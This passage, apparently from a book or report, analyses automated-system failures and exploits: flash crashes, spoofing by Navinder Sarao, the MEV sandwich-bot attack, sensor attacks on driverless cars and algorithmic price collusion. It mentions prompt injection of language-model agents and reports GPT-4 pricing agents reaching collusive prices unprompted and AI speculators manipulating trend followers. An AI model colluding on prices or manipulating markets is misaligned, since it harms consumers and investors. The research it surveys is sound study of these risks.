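Kirilenko and colleagues identified sixteen accounts as high-frequency traders from their trading on the three days before the crash. On those days these accounts made about 34 per cent of all trades by volume, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts in either direction. On 6 May they kept to the same limit, buying as the price began to fall until they held roughly their usual maximum. They then quickly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while the price dropped much further. The statistical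 relationship between their purchases and the price did not change significantly during the fall.

This is good evidence that the fast traders did not do anything unusual that day, but much weaker evidence that they did no harm. Their habit of holding very little and selling quickly is safe for each firm and causes no trouble when other buyers are waiting. But when a sell order many times larger than their combined holding limit arrives, the same habit leads them to resell what they buy within seconds, and the added volume makes the selling program sell faster.

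For slower traders who also bought and sold throughout the day, the usual relationship between their trading and the price did change. No rule required anyone to keep buying E-minis, and the official findings indicate that fewer of these traders were active at times during the crash.

This paper agrees with the official account but does not independently confirm it. Two of its four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees and the other two as contractors, and the regulators had based part of their account on an early version of the paper.

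Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, a separate paper with the same main title, gives a different account of the day. It presents what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down and that this made the crash possible. Arbitrageurs normally connect buyers in one market with sellers in another. If they stop, sellers have to rely on the buyers in their own market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen reports that prices in different markets drifted apart before the plunge, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash.

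At the widest point, a trader could have bought E-minis for more than 1 per cent less than buyers were offering for SPY. This would ordinarily have been an easy profit, but hardly anyone took it. Yueshen estimates that the mutual fund company suspected of causing the crash itself lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling in such conditions.

In the official account, arbitrageurs spread the damage from futures to shares, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen think the damage came from the arbitrageurs' absence. Both accounts may be right about different minutes. Links between markets spread a moderate shock among more buyers, but they also let a large shock reach more markets.

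Another analysis of the seller's records, quoted on the blog of the brokerage Themis Trading, comes close to reconciling the two camps. It found that the company's trades did not directly cause any of the steep drops before the pause, but that about 300 milliseconds after those trades, others sold heavily and the price fell sharply. That delay is too short for a person to have read the screen and decided to sell. It is about what one would expect if other programs were reacting to the company's sales or to some signal that came with them, but one cannot tell which from the timing.

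Researchers cannot settle the matter by simulating the day without the large order, because the trading firms' programs are secret. Yueshen still listed a large order, a technical glitch and a fraudulent trader among the possible causes. By then, American prosecutors had linked deceptive orders by a London trader, Navinder Sarao, to the crash. The evidence best fits an account in which a large sale started the fall in a nervous market and other traders' reactions turned it into a crash. According to the preliminary findings, the same company and others had carried out hedges of similar size before, so the size of the order can't be the whole explanation.

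### The crash of 1962

Markets have crashed and rebounded without computers. On 28 May 1962 the Dow fell 5.7 per cent. It regained most of the loss the next day and the rest by 31 May. Brokers took orders by telephone, clerks handled them on paper, and the ticker, the telegraph service that printed prices, ran more than an hour late. The SEC studied the crash and found no single cause for it either.

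The comparison shows that frightened people can form the same loop as trading programs. Falling prices lead them to sell, which pushes prices down further. The 2010 crash therefore doesn't prove that computers make markets crash. Ben van Vliet, a specialist in high-frequency trading, argued in an interview with aiCIO that automated systems had nothing to do with starting the crash and were probably the reason for the quick recovery, since they bought underpriced shares without emotion.

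Automation shortened each round of the loop. If every round of selling and reaction made the next one 1 per cent larger, five minutes of trading at one round a minute would increase the selling by about 5 per cent. At one round a second, it would grow nearly twentyfold if nothing interrupted it. Traders in 1962 had hours to telephone a client, look for a bargain or decide that the panic was unjustified. In 2010 the steepest part of the fall ended before most traders could have found out what was happening.

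Automation also removed an unwritten common-sense check. A broker with a customer's order to sell a sound company's shares for a penny would probably have phoned the customer first, but the exchange's computers carried out the trade because a buyer and a seller had technically agreed on a price.

Van Vliet's point about the recovery is fair, but a quick recovery helps only investors who still hold their shares. An investor whose stop-loss order went through at the bottom gains nothing when the price comes back twenty minutes later.

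### Sterling at seven minutes past midnight

American regulators introduced pauses for individual shares after the flash crash, but similar episodes followed in other markets. In one of the most closely studied, the pound lost about 9 per cent against the dollar in under a minute on 7 October 2016. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a study by central banks through the Bank for International Settlements, reconstructs the episode to the second.

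Few people trade sterling just after midnight in London. Over eight seconds from 00:07:03, traders sold about £252 million for dollars on one major platform, and the pound fell from $1.2600 to $1.2494. The market coped well up to this point, with buyers still there and the gap between buying and selling prices hardly changed.

At 00:07:15 the price reached $1.24, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where sterling futures also trade, automatically paused trading in them for ten seconds. Nineteen seconds later the pound was at $1.20 and several platforms had no buy orders left. At 00:07:41 someone sold pounds for $1.1491. Within about twenty seconds the price was back above $1.20, and by 00:20 it had settled about 2 per cent below where it had started.

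No order comparable to the sale of 75,000 contracts set off the pound's fall. *Market Functioning* (Salmon, 2017), a speech by the Bank of England's head of markets, describes unusually large selling at a quiet time of day with no clear trigger. A *Financial Times* article about the French president's demand for tough Brexit talks appeared at 00:07:13, but the pound had already been falling for ten seconds and the news was several hours old.

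The central banks did find feedback loops, however, in which banks that had sold options on sterling played an important role. A bank that has sold the right to exchange pounds for dollars at a fixed rate loses money as the pound falls. It protects itself by selling pounds, and has to sell more the further the pound falls. Like the volume rule of 2010, this is prudent for one bank but makes things worse for everyone if many banks do it together. Stop-loss orders probably added to the selling.

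People contributed as well as programs. The staff on duty at that hour had less experience with sterling, lower risk limits, and less knowledge of which trading algorithms suited such conditions. Salmon noted that both human and automated traders withdrew when the price moved unexpectedly.

Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash* reports that a later Bank of England staff paper compared the price moves with those expected from the amount of trading and found that the later drops were abnormal. This agrees with the BIS reconstruction, in which heavy selling moved the price by less than 1 per cent while buyers were present, and much thinner trading moved it several times as far after they left.

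The automatic pause seems to have worked much less well than in 2010. BIS could not separate its effect from that of the fall that triggered it, but concluded that the halt in futures trading had encouraged firms that relied on the exchange's prices to withdraw from other platforms too. A likely reason for the difference is that E-minis trade on only one exchange, so pausing it stopped all trading in them. The same exchange normally handled only about 5 to 10 per cent of sterling trading, so nearly all the selling could continue during the pause.

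## Deception and exploitation by adversaries

Most of the traders in the flash crashes of 2010 and 2016 were trying to make money or limit a loss, and damaged the market as a by-product. Some people deliberately try to make a system go wrong, either by feeding it false data or by exploiting the rule it follows without falsifying the data. Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a language-model agent will read, combines elements of both methods.

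Operators can often catch false data by comparing it with another source. This check does little against an adversary who exploits a system's rules with accurate data, because the other source will confirm the data.

### A false report from a real account

In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American share prices fell sharply within minutes, and recovered almost as quickly once it was clear the report was false.

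Some trading programs scan the news and trade on it faster than a person can read a sentence. When a news agency's account posted a false report of an explosion at the White House, a program that sold in response was working properly, since a real explosion there would be a very good reason to sell. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the account was genuine. But a program could have checked whether other news organisations had the story, and none did.

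However, a firm that waits for a second source to confirm a report will usually just sell later than its rivals. Suppose a firm gains $1 million by selling at once on a true report of a disaster and loses $2 million by selling at once on a false one. Selling at once is then profitable on average if more than two-thirds of such reports are true, and reports from a major news agency are true far more often than that.

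The false report also caused a real fall in prices. Once prices were falling, a trading program that had never received the report could sell in response, and no check on the news would have stopped it.

### Cameras and laser sensors

A driverless car senses the road with cameras and usually also with lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Software then identifies objects in the camera images or the cloud of reflected points. An attacker can change the scene in front of a sensor or shine light into it.

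Many published attacks were tested in conditions far from those of real traffic. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers experiments on how headlights, torches and shadows affect road-sign recognition, and one that tested deceptive surface patterns on a scale model of a car. It also describes GhostStripe, a light-based attack that is invisible to people and, according to its designers, consistently makes software misread signs. Results from a scale model are weak evidence about a full-sized car in traffic. A moving car's cameras capture an object from many angles and in changing light, so an attack has to work across many successive frames.

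*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports outdoor experiments in which attacks using ordinary mirrors worked against a commercial lidar. By redirecting the lidar's beams, the mirrors could make an obstacle appear where there was none or hide a real one. The experiments included a car running Autoware, an open-source driving program, but the larger tests were simulations.

*PaniCar* (2025) examines how an emergency vehicle's flashing lights can disrupt object recognition, even without an attacker. A recognition program gives each object a confidence score and reports only objects that score above a threshold. The flashing lights make a nearby car's score fluctuate, sometimes below the threshold, so the program briefly stops reporting the car. The paper covers seven commercial driver-assistance systems and several recognition programs from research. An attacker could cause the same effect on purpose,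 but ordinary police cars at the roadside are probably the greater danger because there are so many of them.

Other attacks failed when researchers tried them on newer equipment. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on driverless cars' perception, cites *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024), which tested nine lidar models, whereas most earlier studies had used a single older one. Some newer sensors randomly vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it very hard for an attacker to make a chosen false object appear, because each false reflection has to arrive at the right moment. The researchers could still make real objects disappear from some of the newer sensors' data, which takes much less precision.

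These experiments tested sensors, driver-assistance systems and research cars, not a robotaxi company's complete system in commercial service. They show that individual sensors are vulnerable, but they don't measure how often a car that combines several sensors would crash.

### Sarao's orders

Fooling a car takes equipment and a place beside the road and usually earns the attacker nothing, but fooling trading programs can be very profitable. Navinder Sarao, who traded alone in London, made at least $12.9 million this way, mostly on E-minis, the stock-index futures at the centre of the 2010 crash.

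He used market spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand. Spoofing is a borderline case between false data and exploitation. The orders were real while they lasted, anyone could have accepted them, and the exchange reported them accurately. But he did not intend to trade, and an exchange's data does not include traders' intentions.

The CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), which a federal court in Illinois approved, explains how other traders interpreted the orders they saw. The exchange shows how many contracts traders are offering to buy or sell at each of the ten nearest prices on either side of the market, but not who placed the orders. Many traders and trading programs compare the two sides. They treat many more contracts for sale than buyers want as a sign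 that the price will fall, so they sell, and the price then falls.

The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes how Sarao profited from this. He sold contracts that he would later have to buy back, then placed large orders to sell more at prices slightly above the market. Other traders saw the extra supply, and the price dropped. Sarao bought back his contracts at the lower price and cancelled the large orders.

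Sarao had programmers help him automate the work. One program placed four to six large sell orders, usually at least three or four price steps above the best offer. Whenever the market moved, the program moved all the orders within about half a second, so that they stayed visible but too far above the best offer to trade. Together the orders averaged about 2,000 contracts, worth $129 million. Another program used the exchange's queueing rule, under which orders at the same price trade in order of arrival, but an order that grows goes to the back of the queue. When another trader's order of a certain size joined the queue behind Sarao's, the program added one contract to his order, which put it last again.

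| Method | Orders placed | How much of it traded | Gain | Profit per contract on his genuine trades, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of sell orders that moved with the market | 19,888 | 90 orders, at least in part | $9.7 million | 1.7 times |
| Orders kept at the back of the queue | 2,136 | 3.5 per cent of contracts | $1.3 million | 3.2 times |
| Orders for 2,000 contracts, placed by hand and soon cancelled | about 800 | 0.4 per cent of contracts | $1.9 million | more than 16 times |

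Sarao earned very little from each deception. The E-mini's price moves in steps worth $12.50 per contract, or about 0.02 per cent of the contract's value. When he placed 2,000-contract orders by hand, his genuine trades on the other side averaged 185.5 contracts, so a single step in his favour was worth $2,319, close to the roughly $2,350 he made per order. He therefore did not need to fool every program every time, as long as the price moved his way by about one step on average and he could repeat the trick hundreds of times.

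Spoofing was also risky for him. In February 2009 he asked a programmer for an easy way to vary the size of his orders, because otherwise "people will become aware of what I am doing". Three days later he complained that he was "getting hit on my spoofs all the time", meaning other traders were accepting orders he had hoped to cancel.

In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He also admitted misleading regulators by telling Britain's FCA in 2014 that he "rarely" placed orders that moved with the market, when he had placed nearly 20,000. In the civil case the court ordered him to give up his gains and pay a penalty of twice that amount, $38.6 million in all, and banned him permanently from trading on American futures exchanges.

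### Sarao and the crash of 2010

When American authorities charged Sarao in 2015, the CFTC alleged that his orders had contributed to the market conditions that led to the flash crash. On 6 May 2010 his layering program ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time, which was unusually long even for him. Its orders reached 3,600 contracts and made up 20 to 29 per cent of the visible sell orders, enough to make the genuine supply look between a quarter and about two-fifths larger than it was. Between 1:33 and 2:45 p.m. Sarao also placed 135 orders by hand, totalling 32,046 contracts, and cancelled all but three of those orders before anyone traded with them.

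The consent order states that Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, not that he caused the crash. It adds that the regulators' preliminary findings had linked such an imbalance to the disappearance of buyers, and that disappearance to the fall. The plea agreement's account of his scheme lists his orders that day without mentioning a crash. Sarao admitted all of the consent order's findings, but he did so to settle a case and had agreed not to dispute them in public. His admission is therefore good evidence of what he did but weak evidence of how the market responded.

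The timing weakens the case for giving him much of the blame. He switched the layering program off at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. If his sell orders had been holding the price down, removing them should have eased the pressure. But his manual orders continued until 2:45, and he may already have driven some buyers away. By 2:40 buyers were so scarce that his 3,600 contracts nearly equalled all the buy orders on display.

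FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* argues that Sarao did the same thing thousands of times over the years, so it cannot have caused the crash on one particular day. This does not follow, because behavior that is harmless in a calm market can be dangerous in an unstable one. The mutual fund company that sold 75,000 contracts on the afternoon of the crash had also made similar sales before. But its contracts were actually traded, whereas only 81 of the contracts in Sarao's layered orders were traded that day. Sarao probably made a fragile market somewhat more fragile, and the crash might well have happened without him.

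### Baiting the sandwich bots

On Ethereum, a public ledger for cryptocurrency transactions, anyone can usually see an order before it takes effect. Some trading bots, called "sandwich bots", profit from this by placing one trade just before somebody else's and another just after it (Pearl, 2026, *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million*).

Suppose a token costs $1.00 and a pending purchase will raise the price to $1.05. A bot buys first, waits for the other purchase to raise the price, and then sells. The other buyer pays more than they would have without the bot. This trading rule is profitable as long as the other buyer's purchase goes through.

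In April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about $25 million from such bots in about 12 seconds. According to the indictment, as summarised in CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024), the brothers set up 16 validators, computers that take turns adding a new block of transactions to the ledger. They picked out three traders who ran bots and used bait transactions to learn how those bots traded. The Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* alleged that they spent several months planning.

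Besides baiting the bots, the brothers had to change the transactions after the bots had committed themselves. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains how. Many validators use a program called MEV-Boost to get ready-made blocks from specialist builders. A relay between the two passes on a block's contents only after the validator has signed a header, which summarises the block. The brothers' validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and handed over the contents.

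The brothers had placed eight bait transactions, and the bots had arranged their own trades around them. Once the brothers could see the block, they replaced the bait with transactions that sold the bots tokens that had few other buyers. In one example prosecutors showed at trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of tokens.

The bots' owners lost $25 million in 12 seconds, which was about twelve times as fast as Knight Capital's losses and too fast for anyone to have reached a kill switch.

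A jury failed to agree on a verdict in November 2025. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers of all charges, and there will be no retrial. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person receiving it. The relay would have released the block whatever the zeroed fields contained, and Clarke found that they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient".

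The fields therefore deceived nobody, although they look like false data. The brothers instead profited from a bug in the relay and from the way the bots trade around any attractive purchase. Developers have since fixed the bug, according to Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots*. The bots' behavior is harder to fix because trading this way is their entire business.

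The acquittal does not make such exploits legal. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, Clarke wrote that the question was not whether the brothers' conduct was right, or even whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not charged them under. But she noted that they had not traded on a regulated market with rules against what they did, whereas Sarao had. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency think tank quoted in DL News' *Court dispatch*, had objected that the prosecution would impose a "novel and alien code of conduct" on validators. The law may therefore not deter or punish people who exploit someone else's bot.

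### Cones and fifty taxis

In 2023 protesters in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The protesters were exploiting a sensible rule, that a car should not drive with a large object on it, and did not have to deceive the car's sensors. They needed only a traffic cone, which is easy to find, and no knowledge of the software, so the method took far less effort than the laboratory attacks on sensors.

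In a later prank, about 50 people each summoned a car from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, to the same dead-end street. Each request was ordinary and each car responded as it should, so only the number of requests caused trouble. According to the organiser, Waymo eventually stopped accepting rides near the street until the next morning.

Neither trick did much harm beyond blocking a street, but both would be more serious in front of a fire station. Better driving software would not prevent them, because even a car that recognises cones perfectly will not drive with one on its bonnet.

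### Predictable to friend and enemy

Scharre's dilemma is that the predictability an operator needs also helps an attacker, and these cases make it more specific. On the street, the public needs predictability as much as the operator does, because pedestrians can cross in front of a driverless car only if they can count on it to stop. In the markets, someone can learn any rule that reliably makes money.

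Random timing protects lidar sensors without changing how the car drives, but randomizing a system's decisions would be less useful. It would have done much less to stop Sarao, who needed only an average gain. If half of the programs that reacted to his orders had ignored them at random, he would have made roughly half as much per attempt and still profited. If the sandwich bots skipped half of all opportunities at random, they would halve their losses from traps but also their ordinary profits, so the ratio of losses to profits would stay the same. A car that randomly failed to stop for one pedestrian in ten would be unacceptable.

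Random behaviour is more useful when it costs the attacker money. Sarao's complaint about "getting hit" suggests that spoofing becomes unprofitable if other traders accept suspicious orders often enough. This could work against his large orders at the best price, but it would hardly work against his layered orders, because a trader would first have to buy everything on offer at the lower prices. By then the price would have risen, and Sarao's program would have moved the orders further away.

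Secrecy about the rule did not protect anyone in these cases. A rule is hard to keep secret when outsiders can test it easily and as often as they like. The brothers allegedly learned the bots' behaviour by offering them bait, and anybody can learn how a robotaxi responds to a cone by trying it. Sarao needed to know only that many programs use the balance of orders, not how any particular program worked.

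Secrecy about a particular action is more useful. The relay was supposed to hide the contents of a block until the validator had committed to it, and the brothers could not have changed the transactions profitably without seeing them. However, this protection depended on one program checking two fields. Secrecy can also help the attacker. The exchange did not show who had placed which order, so other traders could not see that one man accounted for a fifth or more of the supply.

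Cross-checking is the natural remedy for false data, and it would have exposed the Associated Press message within about a minute. Its value depends on the sources failing independently. If a camera and a lidar are each wrong by chance one time in a hundred, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together only one time in ten thousand. But an attacker who knows about both sensors can try to cause errors in both at once. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the "frustum attack", which arranges false lidar points to match the camera image, and shows its effect on the perception software of Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

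The operator must also decide what the system should do when its sources disagree. A trading program can usually do nothing safely, but the cautious choice for a car is often to slow down or stop, which lets anyone who can create a disagreement stop the car. Stopping may still be a worthwhile defence against false data, since a stopped car is normally better than one that drives into an obstacle it has failed to see, but the operator should expect people to exploit it.

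Cross-checking could not have helped with the cones or the 50 requests, because everything the systems received was true. A limit on bulk requests suits the Waymo prank much better. The company could cap the number of cars it sends to one street, and so would not have to tell pranksters from customers. The cap would also affect real customers when a crowd leaves a concert, but the company could set it lower on dead-end streets, where concerts are rare, than elsewhere.

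A limit on the size of each trade would have helped the sandwich bots more than any attempt to recognise bait. Their owners lost $25 million to eight baits, an average of about $3.1 million per bait. If a bot ordinarily earned $300 from a sandwich, one such loss would wipe out the profit from more than 10,000 successful trades. If the owners had capped every purchase of a thinly traded token at $50,000, and the bots had made one purchase per bait, the brothers could have taken at most $400,000, which might not have justified months of preparation. But the owners would have lost the largest genuine opportunities to rivals without a cap.

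Limits work only if someone can see the total activity. Sarao varied the size of his orders to hide them from other traders, but the exchange could still see how rarely they traded. On 6 May 2010, his layering program changed its orders more than 81,000 times for 81 contracts traded, or about a thousand changes per contract. Honest dealers also change their orders constantly, so a high ratio of changes to trades is a reason to investigate, not proof of spoofing. Sarao's ratio was extreme, but he continued spoofing for nearly five more years.

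## Learning algorithms that collude or move together

The two booksellers' programs followed fixed pricing rules, but many newer pricing and trading programs learn by trial and error. They try different prices or trades, record the profit, and gradually favour whatever has earned the most. Two of these programs can settle on prices well above the competitive level even if nobody programmed them to cooperate and they cannot exchange messages. Economists call this algorithmic collusion.

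### Why undercutting stops paying

Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price. If one shop cuts its price for a day, it attracts some of the other's customers and earns $15. But if the other shop cuts its own price the next day, both earn only $4 that day before they go back to the high price. One day of retaliation makes the first shop's cut a mistake, because it earns $19 over the two days instead of $20.

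A shopkeeper can work this out in advance, whereas a learning program has to find it by experience. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table of estimates, written Q, of the long-run profit from each action in each situation. After every round the program corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here *s* is the situation, such as the prices both shops charged yesterday. The price the program has just chosen is *a*, and the profit it earned is *r*. The new situation is *s′*, and max Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest estimate among the prices *a′* that the program could choose next. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far a single result moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar earned one round later. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries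 another at random, less often over time.

With γ at 0.95, earning $10 a day forever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.95) = $200. A one-day price cut that the rival ignores is worth 15 + 0.95 × 200 = $205, so the program would learn to undercut. If the rival retaliates for one day, the cut is worth 15 + 0.95 × (4 + 0.95 × 200) = $199.30, and the program would learn to leave its price alone. But if α is 0.1 and the program starts by valuing the cut at $205, the first retaliation lowers that estimate only to $204.43, and it takes 20 retaliations to bring it below $200.

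Retaliation can develop in the same way. When a rival cuts its price, a shop will often earn more by cutting its own price than by holding it and losing customers, so a program that tries both will learn to cut in response.

### Two programs and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether this happens when both sides learn at once. They had pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market where a lower price attracted more customers, but not all of them. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. It therefore had to learn 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations, while its rival's behaviour kept changing.

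On a scale where 0 per cent is the profit from ordinary competition and 100 per cent is the profit of a perfect cartel, the pairs of algorithms typically ended up between 70 and 90 per cent. Larger groups were less able to keep prices up, but even groups of four kept more than half of the possible gain.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because programs that had failed to learn might also charge too much. The researchers therefore waited until prices had settled and forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and over the following rounds both gradually returned to roughly their old prices. The cut usually reduced the first program's overall profit. When the researchers lowered γ enough that the programs gave very little weight to future profit, most of the extra profit disappeared. Both results would be expected if the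 prospect of retaliation was keeping prices high.

### Slow learning and real markets

The main objection to these simulations is that the programs learn far too slowly. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and sometimes millions, before their prices settled. Half a million rounds would take 57 years at one price change an hour, nearly a year at one a minute, and six days at one a second. The simulations also kept the same rivals, costs and customers throughout. Few firms would let a program charge random prices for years, and the market would probably have changed by the time it had learned.

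One reply is that a firm can first train its program in a simulated market, where trying random prices loses no money. This answers only part of the objection, because a real rival may respond differently from the simulated one. Q-learning is also a particularly slow method, so its speed is a poor guide to how fast other programs can learn.

Language models need much less practice, since they have already been trained on a great deal of text about prices and competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a market similar to the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, although no version asked them to collude. Under the wording that produced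 higher prices, the agents also expressed more concern in their written plans about starting a price war. The market was still artificial, but the experiment greatly weakens the objection that learning takes too long.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had to infer which stations used pricing software from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as how often prices changed. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose if both had apparently adopted the software, but not if only one had. Margins rose only after a delay, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

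Better judgment of demand by the software would not easily explain this pattern, because a single adopter should then have gained too. But the study cannot show what the programs had learned. Stations were not assigned software at random, and nobody could force one of them to cut its price and watch the response, as the researchers had done in the simulation. The study is therefore stronger evidence that learning programs can raise prices in a real market than that retaliation is the reason.

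### Speculators who hold back

Traders can also profit by competing less hard. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and that the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy between them. For simplicity, assume they pay the final price for all their shares.

| | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2,500 | $105.00 | $12,500 |
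| One breaks ranks | 3,750 and 2,500 | $106.25 | $14,063 and $9,375 |
| Both compete | 3,333 | $106.67 | $11,111 |

Each speculator is tempted to buy more while the other holds back, just as each shop was tempted to undercut. When both hold back, the price in this example moves halfway to the company's true value, compared with two-thirds of the way under competition, so people who rely on it get a less accurate estimate of that value.

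*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) studied whether learning programs would find this strategy. In its simulated market, AI speculators with information about an asset's value trade repeatedly alongside traders who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) reports that in some of the simulated environments the speculators earned almost as much as a full cartel would, and the market became less liquid, meaning harder to trade in without moving the price. The programs reached this outcome in two different ways, depending on how much unrelated trading, or noise, there was.

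When there was little noise, the trading programs learned price-trigger strategies. Each program traded lightly as long as the price stayed near the level expected when all of them did so. If the price moved too far, one of them had probably traded too much, and the others traded aggressively for a while. This is the same retaliation as in the shops' case, except that each program has to infer its rivals' actions from the market price.

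When there was a lot of noise, the price no longer showed which program had deviated from the others, but the programs still made high profits because they had learned to trade too cautiously. Mistakes that discourage large trades last longer than mistakes that encourage them, because a program that underestimates a large trade after bad luck stops making it and never corrects the estimate, while a program that overestimates one after good luck repeats it and corrects the estimate.

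The second outcome is hardly collusion, since no program is deterring another. But it does similar harm to everyone else, and a regulator who looked only for signs of retaliation would miss it.

### Planning against trend followers

According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), newer research by Dou and Goldstein shows how informed AI speculators that plan ahead could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors. These investors buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen, as many trend-following funds do.

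Such manipulation could make prices fragile. Suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $105. Speculators who know that trend followers buy when prices rise could buy until the price reaches $107. The trend followers then push it to $112, and the speculators sell to them. When the buying stops, the price falls back towards $105, and the trend followers sell in response, which may push it well below $105. The speculators do best if none of them sells too early, so they have a reason to coordinate.

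Here the speculators would make prices respond too much to information, at least for a while, whereas in the earlier simulations they made prices respond too little. The trend followers' rule also creates a feedback loop that the speculators can exploit, so the scheme combines collusion with the kind of exploitation used against the sandwich bots.

Hall raised a related possibility in his 2024 speech. He is a former trader and an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches for risks to the whole financial system. A program that predicts other traders' orders might learn that it earns the most when markets are unstable, and it would then profit from making any shock worse. This might not show on an ordinary day, when there is no shock to amplify. Human traders already have the same incentive, and Britain's rules against market abuse are meant to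 restrain them.

### Herding

Programs can also do harm together without acting strategically towards each other. In herding, many traders buy or sell the same thing at the same time, for example because they use similar models, data or risk limits. Herding resembles common-mode failure, but it can happen even if no program contains an error.

When there are many firms, even a slight similarity in their decisions can greatly increase their net trade. Suppose 100 firms each typically buy or sell about $1 million of an asset on a stressful day. If their decisions are unrelated, most of the trades cancel out, and their net trade is typically about $10 million. A correlation of 0.1 between any two firms raises it to about $33 million, and if all the firms do the same thing, it is about $100 million. No firm could see the difference in its own records, since each one still trades about $1 million.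 In general, the typical net trade is √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)) times that of one firm, where *n* is the number of firms and ρ is the correlation between any two of them.

Hall expects a shift to neural networks to increase this correlation over the medium term. Money goes to the traders that perform best, and in some areas it has already moved from people to programs. Early in his career, Hall competed to be the first to trade on American employment figures, which he thinks no sensible person would try now. Once the industry agrees on the best design for a trading program, and such programs can process nearly all the readable data, nobody has a financial reason to fund a different design. Hall suggests the market would then lose some of the resilience it gets from the variety among human traders.

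He compares the result to the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. The hedge fund's founders included Nobel prize winners, and rivals were hiring mathematicians to make similar trades. As more money goes into one strategy, its return shrinks, and traders have to borrow more to keep up their profits. Ignoring interest, a fund that wants to earn 10 per cent from a trade returning 2 per cent needs positions worth five times its capital. If crowding lowers the return to 0.5 per cent, it needs positions worth twenty times its capital, and a 5 per cent fall then wipes it out. After financial crises in Asia and Russia, Long-Term Capital Management almost completely collapsed, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had to coordinate a rescue.

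The comparison also shows that herding doesn't require AI. Hall calls his expectation an intuition, and he accepts that programs trained on different data, with different settings and over different time horizons, could form a market as diverse as today's. New models might even increase diversity at first, he concedes. There seems to be most reason to worry where firms buy their models from the same few suppliers, because they could then share weaknesses without knowing it, even if their trading strategies looked different.

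### What the Bank of England sees

Hall stressed in May 2024 that he was describing possible future programs and had seen nothing like them in the market. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from the use of AI in financial markets, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons). He still named herding as a potential risk, and said the Bank's job was to monitor whether AI use was developing as expected and whether the Bank had missed anything.

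Hall gave another speech, "Principals and Agents", at a workshop on quantitative finance (Bank of England, *Speeches*, November 2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

These statements are consistent, since the two warnings are about what trading agents could do and the statement between them is about what the Bank could see at the time. But the Bank's concern about AI agents in general has become more concrete. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks after Hall's second speech, finds that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control individual agents and the interactions between them. It adds that shared technologies and providers are deepening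 the connections across the financial system. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee considered in the same assessment what might happen when multiple agents respond to similar information.

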